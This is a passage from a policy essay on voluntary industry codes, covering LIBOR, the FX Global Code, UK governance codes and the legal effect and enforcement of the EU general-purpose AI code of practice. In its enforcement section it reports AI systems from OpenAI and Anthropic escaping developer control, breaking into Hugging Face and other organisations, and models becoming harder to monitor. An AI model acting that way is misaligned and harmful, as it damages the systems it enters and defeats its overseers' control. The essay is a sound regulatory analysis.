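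The BBA's loosely worded instructions also caused problems in the criminal courts, which were still interpreting them thirteen years after the scandal. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former trader who had spent more than five years in prison. The trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, an answer influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be genuine. The Supreme Court held that whether an answer was genuine was a question of fact for the jury.

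### The FX Global Code and personal responsibility

Currency trading had a similar scandal soon afterwards. Traders at rival banks shared confidential information about their clients' orders in chat rooms and tried to manipulate exchange-rate benchmarks. In November 2014 British, American and Swiss regulators penalised six banks a total of about $4.3 billion. This time, central banks and the industry wrote a voluntary code. Much currency trading falls outside financial regulation, and it spans too many countries for any single statute to cover.

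The full FX Global Code came out in May 2017. It covers how firms should treat their clients, including how they handle orders and protect information. A firm adopts the code by issuing a Statement of Commitment, which declares that it has taken steps to bring its practices into line with the code, and it doesn't have to be audited first.

The large dealing banks signed up quickly, partly because many central banks said they expected the firms they traded with to sign. Asset managers, which invest other people's money, were slower. They are usually the clients the code protects, so signing gives them compliance work and little obvious benefit. The committee that maintains the code has tried to persuade them by stressing that a firm need only apply it in proportion to its currency business.

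In 2019 the FCA gave the code some legal weight by recognising it under a scheme for unregulated markets. The FCA's *Recognised industry codes* says that following a recognised code will "generally indicate" that someone is observing "proper standards of market conduct". The code isn't mandatory, and a trader may be able to meet those standards in another way.

Recognition matters most to individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, most people who work in British financial firms have a personal duty to observe proper standards of market conduct, even in unregulated business. If a currency trader tells a friend at another bank about a client's large order, the FCA can use the code to help show that she fell below those standards. It can fine her or ban her from the industry, even if her employer hasn't signed the code. The Bank of England's *FCA recognises the FX Global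 and UK Money Markets Codes* describes this as "embedding" the codes in the regime.

The link to individuals makes it harder for a firm to sign the FX Global Code and then forget about it. But it is hard to tell how much behaviour has changed, because the FCA can cite the code in a case without publishing anything about the many traders who follow or ignore it. The FCA also expects people to consider the spirit of the code, not just its wording (Lambert, 2025, *UK Regulator Renews Recognition of FX Global Code*). That discourages them from looking for loopholes but leaves them less certain of what the FCA would punish.

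The code has been revised several times. One early change concerned "last look", a short pause in which a dealer can still reject a client's order. The original text left open whether dealers could trade on information from the order during that pause, and the revised version generally ruled this out. Larger revisions followed in 2021 and 2024.

The FCA recognises a particular version of a code for about three years, so the industry can't change the legal benchmark on its own. The disadvantage is delay, as the FCA recognised the 2024 text only in November 2025, according to the Bank of England's *FCA recognises the revised FX Global Code and UK Money Markets Code* (2025). For most of that year, firms were asked to follow a newer code than the one the regulator had recognised.

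### Guidance that courts must consider

British law on money laundering gives industry guidance a more definite role in court. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), whose members are financial trade associations, writes guidance for banks and other firms. Because the group is a private body, its guidance can't be legally binding. But once the Treasury has approved the guidance, a court must consider it in certain cases.

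Suppose a bank employee accepts several large cash deposits from a customer who turns out to be a drug dealer. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, she has committed a crime if she had reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering and didn't report it. The court must consider whether she followed the approved guidance. If she made all the checks it recommends and found nothing odd, that is strong evidence in her favour. But the court can still convict her if, for example, the customer told her something that would have made a reasonable person suspicious.

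This duty to consider guidance falls between ordinary advice, which a court could ignore, and a safe harbour, which would end the case once the employee proved that she had followed the guidance. The JMLSG warns that following its guidance "does not guarantee" that a firm will avoid liability. LSAG's *AML Guidance* (2024), the equivalent for lawyers, explains that terrorism law and the 2017 regulations on money laundering contain similar duties to consider approved guidance. Barristers don't have to follow the lawyers' guidance, but their regulator may ask them to justify a departure from it.

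The need for Treasury approval stops an industry from deciding alone what counts in its defence, but it also delays changes. Comsure's *HM Treasury has now formally approved the outstanding JMLSG Guidance* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Treasury approved a passage on electronic identity checks that the JMLSG's board had agreed in July 2023. In the meantime, a bank using newer technology could follow the board's text, but courts had no duty to take it into account.

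### Compliance without much explanation

The UK Corporate Governance Code covers how listed companies run their boards. It began in 1992 with a committee led by Sir Adrian Cadbury, after several corporate scandals. It recommends, for example, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. Under the stock market's listing rules, companies must comply with the code or explain why they don't.

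*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined how 245 non-financial companies used this freedom between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that could have applied to almost any company. A sentence such as "the board considers this arrangement appropriate" formally meets the rule but gives shareholders no useful information. The study also found problems with monitoring and enforcement. The system relies on shareholders to judge a company's reasons, which they can't do if the company gives only a standard explanation.

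Compliance later became very high. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, found that 94% of companies complied with all of its provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014 (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*). The provisions a company missed could still be important ones. The FRC's chairman, Sir Win Bischoff, argued that the flexibility of comply or explain had allowed the code to set more demanding standards than strict rules could. He nevertheless announced that the FRC would look more closely at companies' explanations for not complying.

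High compliance may also mean that companies no longer feel free to depart from the code and explain why. The Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity* argues that big index funds own shares in too many companies to consider each one's circumstances, so a company that departs from any of the 2024 code's 41 provisions risks criticism however good its reasons are. It recommends that companies instead explain how they have applied the code's broad principles. *Thirty Years and Done* (Cheffins and Reddy, 2022) goes further and calls for abolishing the code, arguing that much of it is now irrelevant and that expectations of compliance have escalated.

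If these critics are right, investors have made the code nearly mandatory without any change in the law. The code has also grown from the 19 provisions in Cadbury's version as it has become harder to depart from. The early evidence and the later complaints are compatible. Weak explanations gave shareholders little reason to trust departures from the code, which may be why many came to prefer simple compliance.

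### Why the Takeover Code stayed adaptable

The Takeover Panel can still change its rules quickly. In an emergency it can amend the Code first and consult afterwards. It can also make minor amendments without consulting, as it did in December 2025 with its *Minor Amendments to the Takeover Code* (2025). More substantial changes, on companies with several classes of shares and on share buybacks, took effect in February 2026, according to Davis Polk's *UK takeovers mid-year recap* (2026). The Panel's next consultation mainly proposed writing its existing practice into the Code, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Takeover Panel consultation miscellaneous Code amendments* (2026). The Panel can deal with a new problem through its rulings and update the text later.

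The Takeover Panel can change its own rules, and its response to derivatives shows how useful this can be. In the early 2000s some bidders used these financial contracts to gain influence over a company's shares without disclosing a stake. The Panel consulted on the problem in 2005 and changed its disclosure rules in May 2006. Armour and Skeel contrast this with the United States, where the securities regulator probably needed Congress to change the law before it could write a substantive rule against a similar practice.

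But a permanent body isn't enough. The British Bankers' Association could have tightened LIBOR's rules at any time, but it answered to the banks it was supposed to check and had no penalty they feared. The Panel was in a better position partly because its members' interests were more balanced. A bank that advises a bidder this month may advise a target next month, and large investors often own shares in both companies, so most of them gain from a referee who treats both sides consistently. By contrast, many people who lost money from false LIBOR rates had no connection with the association.

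The Panel's sanctions also depend on other firms. A takeover is hard to carry out without banks and brokers, which need a licence and so have a strong reason to turn away anyone the Panel has cold-shouldered. Credit rating agencies were much harder to exclude, because three of them dominated the market and many investors could buy only bonds that one of them had rated. An AI developer whose models have become essential to its customers could be just as hard to exclude. An AI code that copied the Panel's approach would need the support of businesses that developers can't do without, perhaps cloud providers or insurers, and those businesses would need a reason to refuse a valuable customer.

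## What legal effect does the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI have?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on a regulator, whereas the Takeover Code relies heavily on banks and brokers to shun people who break it. A developer can cite its adherence to the EU code as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, but the European Commission can still find that it doesn't. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers.

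### The duties behind the code

The act puts its duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it. The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to all general-purpose AI models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give useful information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them,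 assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out both articles as they now stand.

Most of these duties are broad. Article 55, for example, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which could mean protection against amateur hackers or against foreign intelligence services. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail.

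### How the code came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the member states' governments suggested extending the rules for high-risk systems to cover these models. The European Parliament preferred to write separate requirements into the act, and neither had proposed codes of practice.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper that opposed "un-tested norms" for general-purpose AI models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Negotiators then added codes of practice to the AI Act in closed talks. The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" describes the result fairly well, since providers can choose whether to follow the code but must still meet the act's duties.

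The AI Office organised the drafting and received 427 responses to a public consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen unpaid independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

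European standards committees have to seek consensus, but the code's chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed. AI developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else, including their own workshops. Most other participants met the chairs only in four large plenary sessions, where few people got to speak. This gave the companies facing regulation more opportunity to shape the text. One argument for the arrangement is that developers know the technology best and only they can sign the code. The public can't easily find out how developers used their access, because the chairs may not reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

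The AI Office itself wrote the template for the summary of training content, separately from the code, although Article 56 lists the summary among the matters a code should cover. Every provider must therefore use the template, whether or not it has signed the code.

On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that the code was adequate. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 took effect the next day.

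### From framework to model report

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter gives providers a standard form for documenting their models. The copyright chapter requires them, among other things, to respect machine-readable signals that a website's owner doesn't want the site's content used for training, and to give copyright holders a way to complain. Both chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is by far the longest and is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

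Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, is preparing to release such a model. Under the safety chapter, it first writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible for each part of the work. It must review the framework at least once a year.

Larkfield then identifies the risks its model might pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. For each risk, it tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. Independent outside evaluators should normally take part, but Larkfield can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified.

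Larkfield then compares the results with the limits in the framework, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it has to reduce the risk and reassess the model, or hold back the release. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted customers. It must also protect the model from theft by outsiders and by its own staff.

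Larkfield describes all this in a model report, which it normally sends to the AI Office before release, though it doesn't have to wait for the office to approve it. After release it keeps monitoring the model, updates the report when the risks change, and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines. For example, it must send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Larkfield then uses what it learns from an incident in its next assessment.

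This cycle makes it harder for a developer to release a model without thinking about the risks. But Larkfield largely sets its own limits and is the first to judge whether it has met them, so another developer could follow every step and still accept more risk.

### What following the code proves

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give providers three ways to show that they comply, although no harmonised standard for these models exists yet.

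| What the provider follows | What it has to show | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|---|
| A harmonised standard | That it met the standard | Presumes that it complies, on the points the standard covers |
| The code | That it followed the code | Counts this as evidence and judges the case |
| Neither | That its own measures are adequate | Assesses those measures |

If Larkfield follows the code carefully but its tests miss an easy way to get instructions for a biological weapon, the Commission can still find that Larkfield failed to assess the risk properly. Larkfield can cite everything it did under the code, and the Commission would probably take that seriously.

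Breaking a commitment in the code is not an offence in itself, and Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't list it as a ground for fines. The article lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the act, gives the Commission misleading information, or refuses to take required measures or give access to a model. But a provider that breaks a commitment will need other evidence that it complies with the act.

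Signing still has practical benefits. In August 2025 the Commission promised "reduced burden and increased legal certainty" to providers that sign and follow the code. It has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, while other providers will have to report their own measures and can expect more requests for information. These are enforcement policies rather than rights under the act, so the Commission could change them.

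Companies can also sign individual chapters of the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

### How the code affects fines

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

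*Article 101* requires the Commission to consider the commitments a provider has made under the code when it sets the provider's fine. The Commission has indicated that following the code may reduce a fine, but the article refers only to commitments made and doesn't specify whether they should lower or raise it.

A developer that kept most of its promises has a good argument for leniency. One that promised a particular test and knowingly skipped it has a weaker case, and the promise might help to prove negligence, as evidence that the developer knew what care required. Under the EU's data protection law, regulators can already treat a relevant breach of a code as a reason for a larger fine. The Commission has not yet fined any provider under Article 101, so it is not known whether it will do the same for AI.

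### What "general validity" meant

The AI Act originally provided two ways to endorse a code. The AI Office and the AI Board could assess it as adequate, or the Commission could "approve" it and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a type of decision that must involve a committee of member states. The act didn't define general validity, and readers disagreed about its effect.

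On the broadest reading, the Commission could have imposed the code on firms that never signed it, much as Germany extends wage agreements. A second reading left firms free not to sign but made the code the only accepted way to prove compliance. The two readings would have differed little in practice for Brackwater, Larkfield's rival outside the code. The second reading was hard to reconcile with Articles 53 and 55, which let providers prove compliance in other ways.

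On the narrowest reading, general validity was only the formal approval that providers needed before they could rely on a code. The Commission's published Q&A on the 2025 code and the act's references to an "approved" code seemed to support this reading. But the Commission had endorsed the 2025 code only through the adequacy assessment, so on this reading the code's signatories would have gained no legal benefit. In guidelines issued eight days after the code, the Commission said that an adequacy assessment was enough for providers to rely on it.

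The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) settled most of this by removing the power. According to one of its recitals, or introductory notes, codes "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", but providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

After the amendment, Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the act no longer has a procedure called approval. The recital also cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU, when it should almost certainly cite Article 55(2). A court would probably disregard both errors because the legislators' intention is clear.

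### Common rules and future standards

The Commission still has a stronger power over firms outside the code. Under Article 56(9), it may write "common rules" for meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules would apply to Brackwater as well as Larkfield.

The chairs finished the code about three weeks before that deadline, so the Commission can now use this power only if the code proves inadequate. That could still happen, because the Commission must keep monitoring whether the code achieves its aims. But it would have to reverse its favourable assessment and put the new rules through the committee of member states.

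The threat of common rules probably mattered most during the drafting. Developers knew that if the talks failed, the Commission might write more burdensome rules that they couldn't opt out of. The Omnibus removed the Commission's disputed power to extend a good code but kept its much clearer power to impose common rules if a code is inadequate.

A harmonised standard would also replace the code, at least in part, because providers may rely on the code only "until a harmonised standard is published". If a standard covered cybersecurity but not risk assessment, it would make sense for the code to keep its effect on risk assessment, but the act doesn't say so. The Commission hasn't requested such a standard, so the code could remain the main guide for years, with a review at least every two years, even though the act treats it as temporary.

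### The code on AI-generated content

A second code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. Article 50 of the act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. It also requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with some exceptions. The code includes icons that publishers and others can use to make this disclosure, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

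The marking code's legal effect is less explicit than that of the code for general-purpose models, because Article 50, unlike Article 55, doesn't say that providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. Under the Omnibus, the Commission assesses whether following the marking code is adequate to ensure compliance, and may write common rules if it isn't. A regulator would presumably give weight to a favourable assessment.

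More than 180 organisations had signed the marking code by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), while the general-purpose code had 26 initial signatories. These counts are weak evidence of which code is more attractive, because the marking code is also open to organisations that only use AI to make content.

OpenAI is one of the signatories. It combines a record of a file's origin with SynthID, an invisible watermark, and has extended these methods to audio, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market in August, so it is too early to tell whether signing has changed what they do.

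### How loose wording becomes specific

Many promises in the general-purpose code are still vague. Commitment 8, in the safety chapter, requires providers to allocate responsibility for systemic risk. It also requires them to give the people responsible "appropriate" resources and promote a "healthy risk culture", which almost any company could claim to do.

The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, examines what these words require. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which divides the work into four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report interprets provisions by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as is usual in EU law. It then compares the results with good practice in other safety-critical industries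 and turns them into priorities for providers, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

This kind of reasoning can narrow a vague term. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has an assurance team of two people who can't use the unreleased model, and it calls these resources "appropriate". The ordinary meaning of the word doesn't clearly rule that out. But Measure 8.2 refers to staff, money, information and computing power, and the team's role under Measure 8.1 is to check the company's work on risk, which it can't do without access to the model. EU lawyers also prefer readings that give a provision some practical effect (the principle of *effet utile*). Larkfield's arrangement would therefore probably fall short. Proportionality limits what is required, though, so a small developer wouldn't need a team of fifty.

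A checklist in a report doesn't bind anyone, but once the Commission has published a detailed reading of Commitment 8, a signatory that ignores it will find it harder to argue that the wording was unclear. Larkfield may then face more specific expectations than it had in mind when it signed, even though nobody has amended the code. This is partly a benefit, since otherwise each company would choose the reading that suits it. It also means that the people who interpret the code can have nearly as much influence over what signatories are expected to do as the people who wrote it.

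### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's new powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

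If that account is accurate, the office's approach goes slightly further than the act. The act requires Brackwater to show that it meets the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which isn't quite the same as doing everything in the code its own way. In practice, Brackwater may still organise its answers around the code's chapters, because the officials reading them will know the code best.

In the requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some hadn't published the required summary of their training content or hadn't answered earlier, informal questions. If a company doesn't reply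 to a first request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to answer.

In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. Agents built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

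In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

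OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, so the Commission can compare what they did with what they promised. But lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One reason is probably that the act generally exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's "development" as well as its use. The answer may depend on which models were involved and whether the companies had already released them. If the act doesn't cover internal testing, promises in the code about that testing have less legal weight.

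### Complaints about pace and resources

Some politicians and campaigners think the Commission has been too passive. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack under the act, but it isn't clear whether it did so before the news became public.

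In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow up its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and argued that the EU needs its own way to check claims about things like computing power and test results.

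The complaint about speed is only partly fair. Sending formal requests within three weeks is quick for a new regulator, and the Commission needs evidence before it can accuse a company of breaking the law. It also had no power to fine these developers when the Hugging Face attack happened in July. But the duties had already applied for almost a year by then, and four months after the new powers began, the Commission hadn't opened a formal investigation into either company.

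The point about verification is more serious, because at nearly every step of the safety chapter, the developer writes a document about itself. The AI Office has started to gather other evidence by opening channels for whistleblowers, public complaints and companies that build on others' models, and by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but makes this subject to the normal budget process and sets no minimum number of staff. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether the office has enough power and money.

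## Why do some firms sign a code and others refuse?

A developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe has to meet the AI Act's duties whether or not it signs the EU's code, which is only a way to show compliance. It can therefore compare the burden of complying through the code with that of complying another way. Other codes, like the one that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, have no equivalent statute. Firms deciding whether to sign them have to consider how likely a law is, and whether signing would make it less likely.

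### Comparing the costs

Suppose following a code would cost a firm €10 million. If the firm signed, it would also face a 10% chance of an enforcement case costing €50 million in fines, legal fees and product changes. The expected cost of signing would be €10 million plus 10% of €50 million, or €15 million.

Refusing also costs €10 million, because the firm has to design and document its own safety measures. But the regulator looks harder at firms outside the code, so the chance of an enforcement case rises to 30%. Refusing therefore costs €25 million, and the firm signs. If the drafters had written stricter terms that cost €25 million to follow, signing would cost €30 million in all and the firm would refuse. (These figures are invented.)

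Refusing adds 20 percentage points to the firm's chance of losing €50 million, so avoiding the extra scrutiny is worth €10 million to it. The firm will sign if following the code costs at most €10 million more than complying in its own way.

A regulator that wants a strict code and many signatories can raise that limit by increasing the penalty. If an enforcement case cost the firm €100 million, for example, it would accept terms costing up to €30 million. But a bigger penalty works only if signatories are less likely than outsiders to face a case.

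Only the extra cost of complying with a code matters to a firm deciding whether to sign it. A firm that already does everything in the code faces almost no extra cost, so it is likely to sign early and change little. A long list of signatories may therefore mean only that the code describes what those firms were already doing.

The calculation leaves out some factors that are hard to quantify. Customers may prefer a supplier that has signed, but a signature is also a promise that a regulator or a claimant can later cite against the firm. A large firm may also refuse to sign in the hope of weakening the code or getting better terms in the next version. Firms also have to guess the probabilities used in the calculation, especially when the regulator is new and has never fined anyone.

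### How the threat of a law changes the offer

Where there is no law, what a firm loses by refusing to sign a code depends mainly on whether legislators will pass a law. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator bargaining with a polluter who knows that legislators may impose stricter rules if the talks fail.

As a simplified example, suppose a law would produce 100 units of safety and cost an industry €100 million. Under a voluntary code, firms can choose their own methods, so each unit costs €800,000 instead of €1 million. If the chance of a law is 30%, the industry's expected cost without a code is €30 million, so it would agree to provide up to 37.5 units voluntarily. A government that cares only about safety would accept anything above 30 units, the amount it can expect from a 30% chance of the law.

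If the chance of a law rises to 80%, the government won't accept fewer than 80 units, and the industry will offer up to 100. A more credible threat therefore raises both ends of the range. The two sides' bargaining power determines where they settle within that range. Partly for this reason, Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could make environmental quality either better or worse.

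When the threat of a law is weak, a government can reasonably accept a code that leaves people much less safe than the law would have. A code worth 35 units is better than a 30% chance of a law worth 100, but much worse than the law if it would have passed. This comparison also assumes that firms keep their promises, which is doubtful when a code has no penalties.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) examines how firms can stop a campaign for a law before it starts. Campaigning is expensive because people have to organise, gather evidence and lobby. Suppose a law would be worth €100 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost €30 million. If firms voluntarily take measures worth €75 million, the law would add only €25 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public gets €75 million of benefits, slightly more than the €70 million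 it would have netted by campaigning and winning, and the firms avoid the stricter law.

For the same reason, firms offer less when their critics are poorly organised. If the campaign would cost €80 million, voluntary measures worth a little over €20 million are enough to prevent it.

Maxwell and his colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where membership was higher. This fits the theory, but firms in those states may also have worried about lawsuits, local newspapers or the views of their own employees.

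### Early and late joiners

These models mostly treat an industry as if it made one decision. But if a code prevents a law, every firm benefits, including those that never signed, so each firm would like to leave the work of complying to its competitors.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality*, studied this problem in the Climate Challenge programme. American electric utilities joined it between 1995 and 2000 by agreeing with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Each utility negotiated its own commitments and faced no real penalty for breaking them.

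Participants as a group did not cut their emissions significantly more than other utilities, but early joiners cut theirs more than late joiners. The early joiners had faced more political pressure in their states, depended more on regulators and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. Delmas and Montes-Sancho described the late joiners' cooperation as largely symbolic.

Late joiners could take credit for belonging to a programme that others had made respectable, much as less trustworthy websites seem to have exploited the TRUSTe seal in Edelman's study. The evidence is observational, so it can't establish that joining early caused utilities to cut emissions; some may have joined early because they were already planning cuts. But it does suggest that political pressure affects who joins and when, and that membership numbers are a bad measure of a programme's success.

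### Who signed the EU's AI code

After the final code came out in July 2025, developers with a model already on the market had about three weeks to decide whether to sign. About 26 companies were among the first to do so, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. The Commission accepts later signatures and updates its public list, so 26 is only the initial count.

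In the first year, signatories could spread out the cost of complying with the code at little risk. The Commission said it would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and it could not yet fine anyone under these rules.

Several companies signed despite disliking the law. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, said the company remained concerned that the act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". Mistral said it would sign days after its chief executive joined an open letter asking the EU to delay parts of the act by two years. A company can think a law is bad and still choose the least burdensome way to comply with it.

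The list also included little-known companies such as Lawise and Open Hippo. A small company can sign the whole code without having to do most of what it describes, because the safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Its name then appears on the same list as Google's, which is probably good publicity and may be one reason these companies signed.

### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

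Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His main reasons were that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the act. He also warned that it would hold back European companies that build products on these models.

The second objection affects the cost comparison. If the code requires more than the act does, a company can save money by complying only with the act, as long as it can persuade the Commission that it has complied. Meta had enough lawyers and engineers to try this. A smaller developer might find it cheaper to follow the code, which the Commission has already assessed as adequate.

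Meta may also have had reasons for refusing that it did not give. In 2025 it was the most prominent American company publishing the weights of its leading models, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers. A developer can't easily monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public, but the safety chapter requires monitoring after release. Meta was also defending lawsuits by authors over its training data, so it had reason to be wary of new promises on copyright. Both explanations are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

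Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the act and code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Its choice was unusual because the AI Act expressly lets developers of less capable models limit themselves to the parts on transparency and copyright, which are the parts xAI left out. The Commission accepted the partial signature.

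xAI's choice makes sense if a firm can do the cost comparison separately for each chapter. Allowing this brings in some firms that would otherwise sign nothing. It also lets them leave out the chapters that would change their behaviour most, although in xAI's case the chapter it signed was the longest one.

### The absence of Chinese developers

No Chinese developer was among the 26 signatories, although Alibaba and DeepSeek had published some of the world's most popular open models. Unlike Meta, they did not announce a refusal, so outsiders can only infer their reasons.

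One possibility is that the firms that refused had little to lose by refusing. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters to process each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six, the usual rule of thumb, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training. This is a third of the level at which the act presumes that a model has systemic risk, so the safety duties probably did not apply. Open-source models below that level are also exempt from some of the documentation duties.

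Chinese developers may also have been reluctant to give a foreign regulator detailed information about their models, or have doubted that the Commission could enforce a fine against a company with little business in Europe. A general aversion to European codes is a less convincing explanation, because Alibaba Cloud belongs to the EU's data protection code for cloud services. European customers choosing a cloud provider may ask for evidence that it follows such a code, but someone downloading a free model probably won't.

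### X and the disinformation code

Social media companies faced a similar choice over the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. The voluntary code began in 2018, and a stricter version followed in June 2022. Signatories promised, among other things, to stop disinformation from earning advertising money, work with fact-checkers and give researchers access to data. Twitter was one of the signatories. Musk bought the company that October and later renamed it X.

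In February 2023 the Commission criticised Twitter's first report under the new code for lacking data and information about its work with fact-checkers. Twitter withdrew from the code in May. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied on Twitter, "You can run but you can't hide." He was referring to the Digital Services Act, which would require the largest platforms to deal with the risks of disinformation from that August, whether or not they had signed the code.

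The Commission recognised the code as part of that act's framework in February 2025, and this took effect in July. Large platforms that follow the code can use it to help show that they are reducing the risks of disinformation, but independent auditors must check each year whether they keep their commitments.

X had left more than two years before the code gained this status, without giving a detailed public explanation. Musk's opposition to much content moderation and the company's deep staff cuts are both likely reasons. The coming legal status may have been another, as the Commission had already said it wanted the code to become part of the new framework. Google's behaviour gives this idea some support. In January 2025, shortly before the code gained its new status, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from its fact-checking commitments while remaining a signatory.

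Companies can leave a voluntary code, or promise less under it, before it becomes law. X left the EU's disinformation code but still had to comply with the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million under the act for misleading users about verified accounts, keeping an inadequate record of its advertising and failing to give researchers access to data. The code had also covered researchers' access to data, but the fine was for breaking the act, not for leaving the code.

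### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so firms and the government could strike a different kind of bargain. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short statement on AI safety.

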